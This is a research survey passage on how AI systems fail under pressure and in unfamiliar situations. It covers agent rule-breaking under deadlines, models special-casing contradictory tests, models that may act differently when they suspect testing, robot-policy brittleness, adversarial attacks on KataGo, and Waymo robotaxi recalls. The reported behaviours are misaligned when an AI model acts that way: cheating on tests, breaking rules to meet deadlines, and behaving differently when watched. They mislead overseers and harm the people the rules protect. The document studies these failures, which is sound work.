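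Even the time-pressure runs don't isolate the effect of deadlines, because their messages combine the time left with the cost of delay, task urgency, available resources and the frequency of progress checks. The senders also become more senior, from automated systems to executives. The deadlines range from more than six months away at the mildest level to less than an hour away at the most severe. Across all six kinds of pressure, an average of 35% of a model's failures came before any message and another 23% after the first. If the time-pressure runs followed this pattern, more than half of their failures probably came before the deadline was close.

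When several kinds of pressure are combined, one can account for most of the effect. *MemeEconomy* (2026) tested this with three models that had to reach a points target in a simulation. Raising the target increased the paper's measure of misbehavior by an average of 9.3 percentage points. When the researchers also threatened to remove agents that missed the target, the increase was 29.3 points. Adding a history of losing and blame for it produced no further increase. Nobody has tested the parts of PropensityBench's time-pressure messages in this way.

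The simulation itself may also affect behavior. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) notes that advanced models can reason about whether someone is testing them and may then behave differently. A model that suspects a test might follow the rules more carefully than usual, or it might conclude that the forbidden tool is fake and use it, though it would never use a real one. The scores don't show which effect is larger.

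*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) describes another source of bias. Researchers might keep adjusting a threatening scenario until a model misbehaves, then remove the threat and see less misbehavior. Some of that drop would occur even if the threat had no effect, because they chose the original scenario for its bad result. To avoid this, Järviniemi and colleagues independently varied 12 features of their scenarios, none of which was a deadline, across 23 models. The largest effects came from instructions to pursue a goal, conflicts between the model's goal and people's wishes, instructions about acting independently, and explicit warnings against unwanted behavior.

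### Isolated deadlines and newer models

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested a deadline separately from other pressures. They had 12 models act as a purchasing assistant. An environmental regulation covered purchases over $1,000, and the certified vendors charged nearly twice as much as the others. An employee then pressed the assistant in one of nine ways, such as citing a deadline or a tight budget, or claiming a manager's permission.

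The deadline was the most effective. When the assistant's instructions mentioned the regulation as a fact rather than a command, along with a small and unlikely fine, no model chose a certified vendor more than 9% of the time, and 10 of the 12 never chose one.

Several models, however, rarely complied in that setting even without a deadline. Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 10%, so their compliance had little room to fall. The effect is much clearer for GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash, which complied at least 84% of the time without a deadline but 9% and 0% of the time, respectively, with one. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, but chance can't explain drops this large.

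Okamoto and colleagues also added an instruction to follow all applicable laws whatever the user asked. With the deadline and the small fine still in place, Qwen 3.5 Flash complied every time. Four other models complied 35% to 45% of the time, and the remaining seven at most 16%.

In this experiment, the certified vendors deliver in seven or eight days and the others in two or three, so an assistant that follows the rule may miss the deadline. The models may have been responding to this conflict between the rule and the deadline more than to the urgent tone. A version in which a certified vendor could deliver just as fast would separate the two effects.

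Urgent wording had a much smaller effect in *From Evidence to Action* (2026). The researchers withheld information an agent needed to act properly, and counted how often it acted anyway. When they added a general message about urgency, one agent's count went from 23 to 18 of 43 cases, another's went from 20 to 18 of 43, and a third's stayed at 23 of 42. These differences are small enough to be chance. Together with the purchasing results, this suggests that deadlines matter mainly when an agent must break a rule to meet them. However, a test with about 43 cases per agent could fail to detect a moderate effect.

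No one seems to have published a rerun of PropensityBench's time-pressure condition on models from late 2026. The closest evidence about them comes from *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (Ozer, Demir and Akbas, 2026), which tested 44 model versions on small programming tasks. One of five automatic tests contradicted the written instructions, so an agent could pass all five only by cheating, usually by writing a special case for that test.

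The agents cheated in 64.7% of attempts without pressure, 67.2% after a message saying they had already failed three times, and 61.4% under a threat of shutdown. Cheating rates varied far more between models. Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, cheated in 80% of attempts. Claude Opus 5, from a month later, cheated once in 60 attempts, and the next three Claude versions never cheated. GPT-6.1 Sol never cheated either, and it told the user about the contradictory test in 87% of its reports. But Kimi K3.1 Pro, from October 2026, cheated in 90% of attempts.

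PropensityBench's averages are therefore a poor guide to any particular current model. But Ozer and colleagues didn't test deadlines, and special-casing a test is a much milder violation than using a dangerous tool. A model that never cheats on their tasks could still break a purchasing rule to meet a deadline.

### Losing track of elapsed time

An agent can respond strongly to the word "deadline" and still track elapsed time poorly. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) had language models negotiate with each other within a time limit. They closed more deals when every turn began with a short reminder to act with urgency than when it began with the time remaining. They also did well when the limit was a number of turns. The models could evidently negotiate faster, but they had trouble using a clock to determine when to do so.

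The same weakness affects everyday decisions about whether information is still current. An agent that looked up a share price three hours ago should check it again before answering a new question about it, but it needn't recheck the radius of the Earth. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, call the failure to account for elapsed time temporal blindness.

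Cheng and colleagues built a set of 1,864 conversations in 76 settings, ranging from archives that hardly change to stock markets and intensive-care monitors. In each conversation, an agent has already used a tool, and the user then asks something that depends on the result. They made three versions with different gaps before the last question. In fast-changing settings, the gaps averaged three seconds, three minutes and three hours. In slow-changing ones, they averaged three minutes, three days and three months.

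At least five people judged whether the agent should use the tool again or answer directly. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases in which people clearly agreed, and scored each model by

$$\mathrm{NAR} = \frac{1}{2}\left(r_{\text{call}} + r_{\text{direct}}\right).$$

Here $r_{\text{call}}$ is how often the model made a new tool call when one was needed, and $r_{\text{direct}}$ is how often it answered directly when one wasn't. A model that always calls the tool gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing.

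Without timestamps, the three versions of a conversation look the same to a model, so it is unsurprising that the best of 18 models scored just above 55%. But no model scored above 65% even when every message carried the date and time. With timestamps, most models called tools more often, whether or not the old information was still good. Stating the elapsed time directly raised a few models' scores by at most 4 points and didn't help most of them, so difficulty with subtracting dates doesn't explain the low scores.

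Cheng and colleagues also found that models called tools more often in longer conversations, even among conversations with similar time gaps. The models may have used the number of messages as a rough substitute for time. Step-by-step reasoning hardly helped. Fewer than 4% of the Qwen3 models' reasoning traces included a timestamp, and at most 16% used any word about time.

A general reminder to consider elapsed time had little or no effect. Adding example rules for when to check again helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini substantially, but most other models improved little. Further training worked much better. Cheng and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the response people preferred in each pair. All five models they trained improved greatly, including on 26 settings excluded from the training data. These models had at most 8 billion parameters, and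 each test case involved a single decision at the end of a conversation. An agent partway through a long task would also have to detect an approaching deadline without a new question to prompt it.

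## Why policies fail in situations they were not trained on

Training puts little weight on a rare event because the event barely affects the policy's average error. Suppose one training example in 10,000 shows a person stepping in front of the robot, and the policy gets all of these wrong. Fixing all of them would lower its average error by 0.01 percentage points, the same as cutting the error on ordinary examples from 2.00% to 1.99%. A handful of examples also covers few versions of the event. A policy trained on four people stepping out from the left may not respond usefully when someone comes from the right.

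Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, measured how well a robot can perform using only similar examples. They tested a program with no trained policy on LIBERO, a simulated tabletop benchmark. At each moment, the program looked up the most similar moments in 1,693 demonstrations and blended the actions that had followed them. It succeeded 91.7% of the time, but only 77.4% of the time with a tenth of the demonstrations. Six of the nine vision-language-action models (VLAs) they tested scored higher than 91.7%, up to 97.7%. Yet the VLAs' actions were closer to the training demonstrations than people's actions were when they demonstrated the same tasks again. A robot can therefore do well on LIBERO with little ability to handle anything new.

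### Cues that work only in training

In six of the ten tasks in one part of LIBERO, the object that the robot must pick up starts in exactly the same place in all 50 test layouts. In the other four tasks, its position varies by at most 1.9 cm. The training demonstrations start with the object within 5 mm of these positions. A policy could fit this data equally well by learning to find the object or by learning just to reach for the usual spot.

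In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) tested two policies on standard layouts and then with the object moved by 4 to 12 cm. To make sure the tasks were still feasible, they kept only the placements where another vision-language-action model succeeded at least 75% of the time. On the standard layouts, X-VLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ had nearly the same success rate, at 97.8% and 98.2%. With the object moved, X-VLA's rate fell to 22.1%, while that of $\pi_{0.5}$ fell only to 89.5%.

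Both policies replanned after every 10 actions in this test. When $\pi_{0.5}$ replanned only after every 50 actions, its default, it reached the moved objects only 40.2% of the time. Replanning more often made no difference to X-VLA. Perhaps $\pi_{0.5}$ had learned to locate the object and needed new images to correct its reach, while X-VLA mostly went to the object's old position.

VLALagBench contains a similar test, with no latency and targets moving at only 1 mm/s. Wen and colleagues placed each target at new starting points along its path. These are the success rates of the three VLAs, which all succeed about 97% of the time on the standard layouts:

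| Task | $\pi_{0.5}$ | MolmoAct2 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop into basket | 93.0% | 83.0% | 52.0% |
| Place on plate | 93.5% | 74.0% | 56.0% |
| Grasp bowl | 98.5% | 99.5% | 98.0% |
| Open drawer | 94.5% | 81.0% | 69.5% |

GR00T lost almost half of its successes on the basket task when only the basket's starting position changed. The robot had at least twice the usual number of actions, so lack of time doesn't explain the drop. Grasping performance hardly changed for any of the policies, so the effect depends on the task as well as the policy.

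A policy can also learn to rely on the scene and ignore the instruction. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the VLA OpenVLA-OFT blank instructions, and its success at picking up objects stayed about the same. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to fetch the original object. Each scene had appeared with only one task in training, so the policy could identify the task from the picture alone.

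Some other policies depend too much on the exact wording of their instructions. When Ide and colleagues added two irrelevant words to the instructions, one model's success rate fell by 76 points. The affected models still switched tasks when given another task's instruction, so they weren't ignoring language.

### Confident output on strange inputs

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed a bottle of salad dressing from a scene. A person would have stopped and looked around for it, but the robot still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed its gripper on air. When they put a can of soup there instead, the robot picked up the soup. It also carried out the original task when the instruction was a string of random letters.

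Ordinary imitation training doesn't teach a policy to respond that none of its learned actions fits the situation, because no demonstration shows that response. Many robot policies output only movements, with no measure of confidence.

Where a network does output probabilities, they can be misleading. Suppose it gives two options raw scores of 1 and −1. The usual formula, softmax, turns these into probabilities by comparing their exponentials, which gives the better option

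$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+e^{-1}} \approx 88\%.$$

Far from the training data, many networks behave almost linearly, so a more extreme input can produce more extreme scores. If a policy scores two actions at 5 and −5, the softmax formula gives the first a probability of 99.995%, even if the training data contained nothing like the input. Detecting unfamiliar inputs therefore usually requires a separate runtime monitor.

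### How small errors compound

Demonstrations come from people who are good at the task, so they contain few examples of what to do after a mistake. If a learned policy drifts a centimetre off the usual path, its next observation differs slightly from the training data. Its next action is then slightly worse, and the policy drifts further.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a bound on the resulting damage in 2010. Let $T$ be the number of steps in a task. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the policy chooses differently from the demonstrator, averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits. Each step costs between 0 and 1. The chance of at least one mistake during the task is at most $\varepsilon T$. After a mistake the policy may be in unfamiliar states for the rest of the task, which can cost up to $T$. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

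$$\varepsilon T \times T = \varepsilon T^2.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, this is $0.1 \times 100 = 10$. If the policy could recover from each mistake immediately, a mistake would affect about one step instead of a hundred, and the total would be about $\varepsilon T = 0.1$.

In 2011, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published a method for getting close to the lower figure. DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, goes like this:

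1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask an expert what action to take in each of these states.
4. Add the answers to the training data, train again and repeat.

The data now include the states that follow the policy's own mistakes. The bound becomes roughly $u\varepsilon T$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if an expert acts from then on. For a small slip, $u$ is about 1, which gives the 0.1 above. But if the arm knocks a glass off the table, even an expert can't undo it, so $u$ can be nearly as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears. The error rate $\varepsilon$ now also refers to the states that the learner reaches, where it may be harder to keep at 0.001.

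Both results are upper limits, and a real policy may drift back to the demonstrated path by luck. Still, Fei and colleagues found that success rates fell sharply when they changed the arm's starting posture, which puts the robot off the demonstrated path from the first step. OpenVLA-OFT fell from 97.1% to 37.2%, and $\pi_0$ from 94.2% to 6.6%. Compounding errors probably contributed, but the test doesn't isolate their effect, because the new posture also changes the camera images.

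### Benchmarks that change the scene

In 2025, Fei and colleagues tested ten models on LIBERO-Plus, their benchmark of 10,030 variants of LIBERO's tasks. The variants change the camera position, the arm's starting posture, the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise or the layout of objects. Most of the models performed well with new backgrounds and worst with a moved camera or a new starting posture.

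Newer models do much better. On a sample of 420 variants, Grachev and colleagues measured 85.5% for $\pi_{0.5}$ and 82.6% for MolmoAct2, compared with 42.9% for the older $\pi_0$. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% on the full set for ABot-M0, which had no extra training for these variants.

These scores are hard to interpret, though. Grachev and colleagues' lookup program scored 82.4% on the same sample, higher than seven of the nine VLAs. Many of the variants may therefore require only matching the scene to the right demonstration and replaying its recorded motion. Ide and colleagues also point out that 85% of the benchmark's instructions mistakenly end with leftover settings such as "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381". When they removed this text, a version of SmolVLA improved from 7.3% to 59.0% on one group of tasks. Eight of the ten models they tested changed by at most 8.2 points, so the error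 matters mainly in comparisons that include SmolVLA.

LIBERO-PRO, also from 2025, is a harsher test that moves or alters objects, rewrites instructions, changes the task and alters the surroundings. When it moved objects, OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ failed every attempt in one group of tasks, while $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded 38% of the time. Zhou and colleagues conclude that high LIBERO scores largely reflect memorization. This seems right for many policies but too strong for $\pi_{0.5}$, given how well it found objects up to 12 cm from their usual places when it replanned often.

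The most detailed successor is *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which adds faults in the robot's position sensors and in the delivery of its commands, for a total of 22 kinds of change at three strengths. Under these changes, the success rates of seven VLAs fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. Blocking part of the camera's view did the most damage. Models kept an average of only 33% of their normal success rate when the view was partly blocked, and 48% when commands were delayed.

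Weaknesses differed sharply between models. $\pi_{0.5}$ kept 67% of its normal success rate under mild motion blur but only 0.5% under strong blur, while TBD-VLA kept about 68% at every strength of blur. When the position readings disappeared at the strongest setting, TBD-VLA kept only 0.5% of its normal success rate, while $\pi_{0.5}$ hardly changed. A policy's average score is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle a particular fault.

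The average also depends on which changes the researchers chose. $\pi_{0.5}$ scored 62.7% on LIBERO-MOR and 85.5% on the LIBERO-Plus sample. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026) cites two further successors, LIBERO-X and LIBERO-Para, which covers paraphrased instructions.

### A gap in a superhuman Go program

Robot policies may fail in new situations because they're still fairly weak. KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go, is far stronger than any human player. It learned by playing against itself, and it chooses moves with a neural network and a tree search like the one Muppidi and colleagues used. Its developers measure the amount of search in visits, or simulated lines of play per move.

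In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. The opponent could see how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but not the network's internal numbers. It played repeatedly against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones.

The first attacker beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. After the researchers added a fixed rule against such passes, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

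The researchers then trained a new attacker against the patched program. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then captured the whole ring. The attacker lost to amateurs, but KataGo misjudged the ring so badly that it typically rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

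KataGo can search for longer before each move, so the ring attack directly tests whether more search can make up for a gap in training. With 4,096 visits per move, already enough for superhuman play, KataGo lost 97% of games to the attack. In 50-game tests, it lost 82% with a million visits and 72% with ten million. About 2,400 times as much search prevented only about a quarter of the losses. At ten million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on a fast home computer.

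Search probably helps so little because the same network evaluates the position at the end of each line of play. If the network evaluates rings wrongly, most lines give the same wrong result until the search reaches the capture.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning and lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version that used only 32 visits. But after further training against the new version, the attacker won again with a slightly different ring.

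Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested stronger defences. They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had trained on more ring positions. They also ran nine rounds in which an attacker and KataGo took turns training against each other. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same work, gives some of the results at higher search. Each row below shows a different attacker, trained or retrained against that defence:

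| Version of KataGo | Attacker's wins | Attacker's wins against more search |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million |
| May 2023, some ring positions | 47% at 4,096 visits | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023, more ring positions | 65% at 4,096 visits | 27% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | 81% at 512 visits | 4% at 4,096 |

More search helped the defended versions much more than the original, but other attackers still beat them at high search. At 65,536 visits, one attacker won 56% of games against a May 2024 version, and another won 42% against the version from the nine rounds. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, and a human player could easily handle them.

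Some people suspected that KataGo was vulnerable because its type of network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It still lost 78% of games to a ring attack at 65,536 visits. The researchers suspect that self-play training is the cause, because a program that plays only opponents of its own strength may never explore such positions. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined the two types of network and cut an attacking program's success from 70% to 24%. But earlier defences also did well against existing attackers, so the harder test is an attacker trained against the new network.

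All of these attackers searched for KataGo's weaknesses. Although many people had used the program since 2019, Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the ring before. Their result shows that a policy can be superhuman on average and still have a severe weakness, but it does not show how often such weaknesses cause trouble when nobody is looking for them.

### What training remedies cover

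More training on ordinary examples can make a policy worse at handling unfamiliar ones. Ide and colleagues trained $\pi_{0.5}$ further on individual tasks with scripted demonstrations. On one task, success on the standard layouts stayed at 100%, but success with moved objects fell from 93.3% to 34.7%. Further training on LIBERO's own human demonstrations did less harm, lowering success with moved objects by an average of 6.6 percentage points.

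Varying the training conditions works better, because an incidental cue no longer predicts the right action. Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 successful demonstrations with varied scenes and used them to train a version of OpenVLA-OFT further. Its success on LIBERO-Plus changed as follows:

| What changes in the test | Before | After varied training |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 55.6% | 92.8% |
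| Image noise | 78.6% | 89.3% |
| Object layout | 68.7% | 77.6% |
| Instruction | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Background | 91.0% | 93.9% |
| Lighting | 92.7% | 94.9% |
| Arm's starting posture | 21.7% | 30.3% |
| All variants | 67.9% | 79.5% |

The camera result is impressive, but the robot still failed more than two-thirds of the time from a new starting posture. Changing how the policy represents its actions may help more with new postures. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes a policy that expresses movements relative to the scene it observes instead of in fixed coordinates. That policy succeeded in 66.0% of tests of the same kind.

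Varied training also covers only the kinds of change that the designers thought to include. When Fei and colleagues applied changes to OpenVLA-OFT in pairs, the results were consistently worse than they would have been if the effects of the changes were independent. For example, if one change leaves 80% of a policy's successes and another leaves 70%, the two together would leave 56% if their effects were independent.

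Recovery data addresses compounding errors. DAgger collects it systematically, and RECAP also uses expert corrections. These corrections cover situations the policy reaches through its own mistakes in the conditions where it practised. They don't prepare it for a new object or a failed sensor, and an expert can't safely demonstrate recovery from every accident. Developers can also trace a robot's successes and failures to the demonstrations that most influenced them, using a method presented in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026). This can reveal a misleading cue, but only after the robot has run.

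Showing rare events more often in training increases their weight. If an event makes up one example in 10,000, repeating it a hundred times raises its share to about 1%. Even a tiny share of ring positions in KataGo's training was enough to stop a known attack, but slightly different rings still worked. Repetition adds no new versions of the event, and it can distort ordinary behaviour. For example, a car trained on too many examples of pedestrians stepping out may brake for people standing at the kerb. In their nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues used a much larger share of games against attackers, and accepted that KataGo might play ordinary games less well.

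Explicit reasoning could help when a situation is a new combination of familiar parts. Schneider and colleagues' game-playing models lost less performance on unseen tasks when they reasoned first. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, a robot could put a bowl on the stove and turn on the stove, but failed when told to do both in one instruction. A planner that split the instruction in two might fix this, though Zhou and colleagues didn't test one. Reasoning is less useful when the system misperceives the situation. A robot that mistakes a can of soup for salad dressing would plan around the wrong object, much as KataGo searched millions of lines of play and still misjudged the ring.

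## What robotaxis show about rare situations on the road

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Its cars combine learned networks with programmed rules. They are the best-documented example of how such a system handles rare situations in real use, because US companies must report driverless crashes to the government and explain safety recalls in public filings. On average, the cars are in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but they have repeatedly driven into closed freeway lanes, and some blocked streets during a power cut.

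### The average record

By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo publishes a comparison with human drivers in the same areas. It counts every crash that injured anyone, inside or outside the car, regardless of who was at fault:

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
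| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. It builds the human benchmark like this:

1. It takes police crash records and state estimates of miles driven for passenger vehicles in the areas where it operates, leaving out freeways.
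2. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. A collision between two human drivers counts twice, because the mileage of both cars is in the total.
3. It corrects for injury crashes that never reach the police, which a federal study puts at about 32% of the total.
4. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since dense areas have more crashes.

Waymo therefore produced both halves of the comparison, but its researchers published the methods in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The result also doesn't depend much on the most debatable steps. The reduction would still be about 74% without the correction for unreported crashes. Crashes in which an airbag opened also fell by 82%, a figure that involves neither that correction nor human judgment about injury.

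San Francisco accounts for about three-fifths of the 841 injury crashes that the cars avoided, by this calculation, because the human benchmark is more than three times as high there as in Phoenix, while Waymo's crash rate is fairly similar in every city. If the San Francisco benchmark were twice as high as it should be, the actual overall reduction would be about 76%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles and also concluded that Waymo's cars crash less often than people. Its researchers judged that 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes were serious enough that a person would probably have reported them to the police (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*).

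The benchmark covers all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so a sober and attentive driver would be harder to beat. The comparison also includes little or no snow, and there are still too few miles to compare deaths. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

### Into closed freeway lanes

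Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because its cars have driven too few miles on them. In 2026, the cars also had more trouble with closures on freeways than anywhere else.

Waymo described the first incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the form it used to explain the recall to the regulator, NHTSA. On 11 April, a car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a planned construction zone. Five cars did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes to improve how the cars detected and responded to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes where construction was under way.

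Twelve of these 13 incidents happened on two days. The cars run much the same software, so if one car misreads a closure, the next one to arrive is likely to misread it too. Human drivers also misread closures, but not all in the same way.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles, all those that could drive on freeways without a driver. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) describes the danger as a car entering a closed zone and continuing "at speed". The recall was a software update, which Waymo began installing on 16 June. The company resumed freeway trips on 25 June.

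The update made the cars better at recognizing construction zones and gave these zones more priority over other freeway hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to let remote staff do more for a car that entered one.

There were more incidents in the autumn. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) summarizes Waymo's later recall documents, which list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The last three apparently involved the cars that entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

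A day later, a Waymo encountered a traffic break on Interstate 280. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police cars with flashing lights weave slowly across every lane to hold traffic back, for example while someone clears debris ahead. Hogan was confused on first encountering one but slowed down and stayed behind the police. The Waymo tried to overtake them and drove briefly onto the shoulder before they blocked it.

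### California's ban and two more recalls

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's robotaxis from freeways on 11 November. It cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and pointed to the workers in construction zones that the cars kept entering. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the DMV imposed the ban despite the corrective actions and restrictions already in place. According to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the ban applies to Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing and lasts until Waymo corrects the problems.

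Waymo then paused freeway driving in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, its other freeway markets (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 20 November it announced two more recalls, which appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars.

One recall concerns closed freeway lanes. By the end of November, Waymo's only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerns intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. Some cars had failed to stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to, and Waymo corrected this with a software update before it filed the recall.

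Waymo reports no collisions or injuries in the autumn closed-lane incidents, and its June filing doesn't describe any in the spring ones. The DMV acted because of the danger to people working on the road, before anyone was hurt.

### When every car asks for help at once

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car may also ask a person at a remote center to confirm that its choice is safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but that their requests for confirmation came in a spike. The resulting backlog delayed the answers, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

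*Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing. A resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymos crowded one intersection and that a ride-hailing driver had to swerve between them. Mayor Daniel Lurie asked Waymo to remove the cars after hearing that they were obstructing emergency vehicles, according to The San Francisco Standard (2025). Waymo paused the service, had the cars pull over and returned them to their depots in waves.

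Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. A calculation with invented numbers shows how such a system can fail suddenly. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every five hours, and each answer takes a person one minute. The 200 requests an hour keep three or four people busy. If ten people are on duty and the requests arrive independently, a car has to wait for a free person only about one time in 400.

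During a power cut, the requests aren't independent. Suppose each moving car now sends two requests an hour. If all 1,000 cars were moving, they would send 2,000 requests an hour, but ten people can answer only 600. The queue grows until about 700 cars are standing still and the 300 or so still moving send only 600 requests an hour. Stopping is a reasonable backup when one car needs help, but it becomes a hazard when hundreds of cars do it, because each stopped car blocks the traffic behind it.

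The company could hire more people, but in this example it would need at least 34, and most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Waymo chose instead to reduce the requests, with an update that gives the cars information about a power cut in the area so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. If this reduced the requests in the example to one per car every two hours, ten people could handle the total of 500 an hour. But people would check fewer of the cars' decisions, so they may catch fewer mistakes.

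### What the filings leave out

The public documents don't establish whether a learned or a programmed part of the cars failed at the closures. In its filing with NHTSA, Waymo wrote that the Bay Area cars had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. If the cars didn't recognize the zone, the problem was probably in perception, which relies heavily on learned networks. If they recognized it but ranked another hazard higher, the fault was in how they chose their path, and either a learned network or an engineer's rule could have set that ranking.

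Waymo left the space for the cause of the defect blank in both the June and July versions of its recall filing. The cause can't be inferred from the description of the remedy either, because the update changed recognition, priorities and speed together. Waymo did specify that its cars in Phoenix failed to recognize the closure signs, but not why. The signs may have been unlike those in the training data, or the car may have lacked information about a closure that the road authority had planned in advance.

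The cause of the problem during the power cut is a little clearer. A learned component may have decided when a car was unsure enough to ask for confirmation, but the backlog came from a design fault in the backup, a confirmation protocol that people at Waymo had designed and hadn't adjusted to the size of the fleet. These incidents are therefore evidence about whole robotaxi systems in rare situations, and only indirect evidence about learned policies.

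### How both records can be true

The crash comparison and the list of incidents measure different things. The injury count doesn't include a car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anything, or a stalled car that delays an ambulance. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records don't include untouched vehicles. Most importantly, the comparison excludes freeways, where the closures happened.

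Even if all 13 of the spring incidents had ended in injury crashes and Waymo had counted them, the average would barely have changed, though the crashes would have been a disaster for the people in those construction zones. Waymo's total would have risen from about 182 to 195, and the reduction would have fallen from 82% to 81%.

Waymo argues that its crash rates couldn't be so low if its cars failed in many of the challenging situations that people handle. This is convincing for events such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. One driver may rarely see this, but a fleet that drives millions of miles a week encounters it regularly, so Waymo has plenty of examples to learn from and failures would show up in the crash rate. The argument is much weaker for events that are rare even for a large fleet, such as a power cut across a third of a city.

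The incidents don't show that the cars handle closures worse than people do. Human drivers also enter work zones by mistake, and the recall filings don't say how often people do this or how many freeway miles Waymo's cars had driven.

### Why one fix may not cover the next closure

People can close a road in many ways, and Waymo's cars mishandled several. In April they missed signs at a ramp. In May, after Waymo had responded to that, they drove between cones. The June software update addressed construction zones in general, but more closed-lane incidents followed in the autumn.

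The June update shows how narrow a fix can be. It improved how the cars respond to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone. The November traffic break involved emergency vehicles on an otherwise open freeway, so this improvement wouldn't have applied if the car detected no construction zone there. Similarly, the KataGo developers trained their program against one ring attack, and it then lost to a slightly different one.

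Changing what a car prioritizes can also cause problems in other situations. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or stop arm out. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, had asked the company about 19 documented cases of its cars illegally passing school buses in Austin. Waymo's description of the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) mentions features that keep its cars from impeding priority vehicles. This suggests that a rule about keeping out of the way may have conflicted with the rule about staying stopped.

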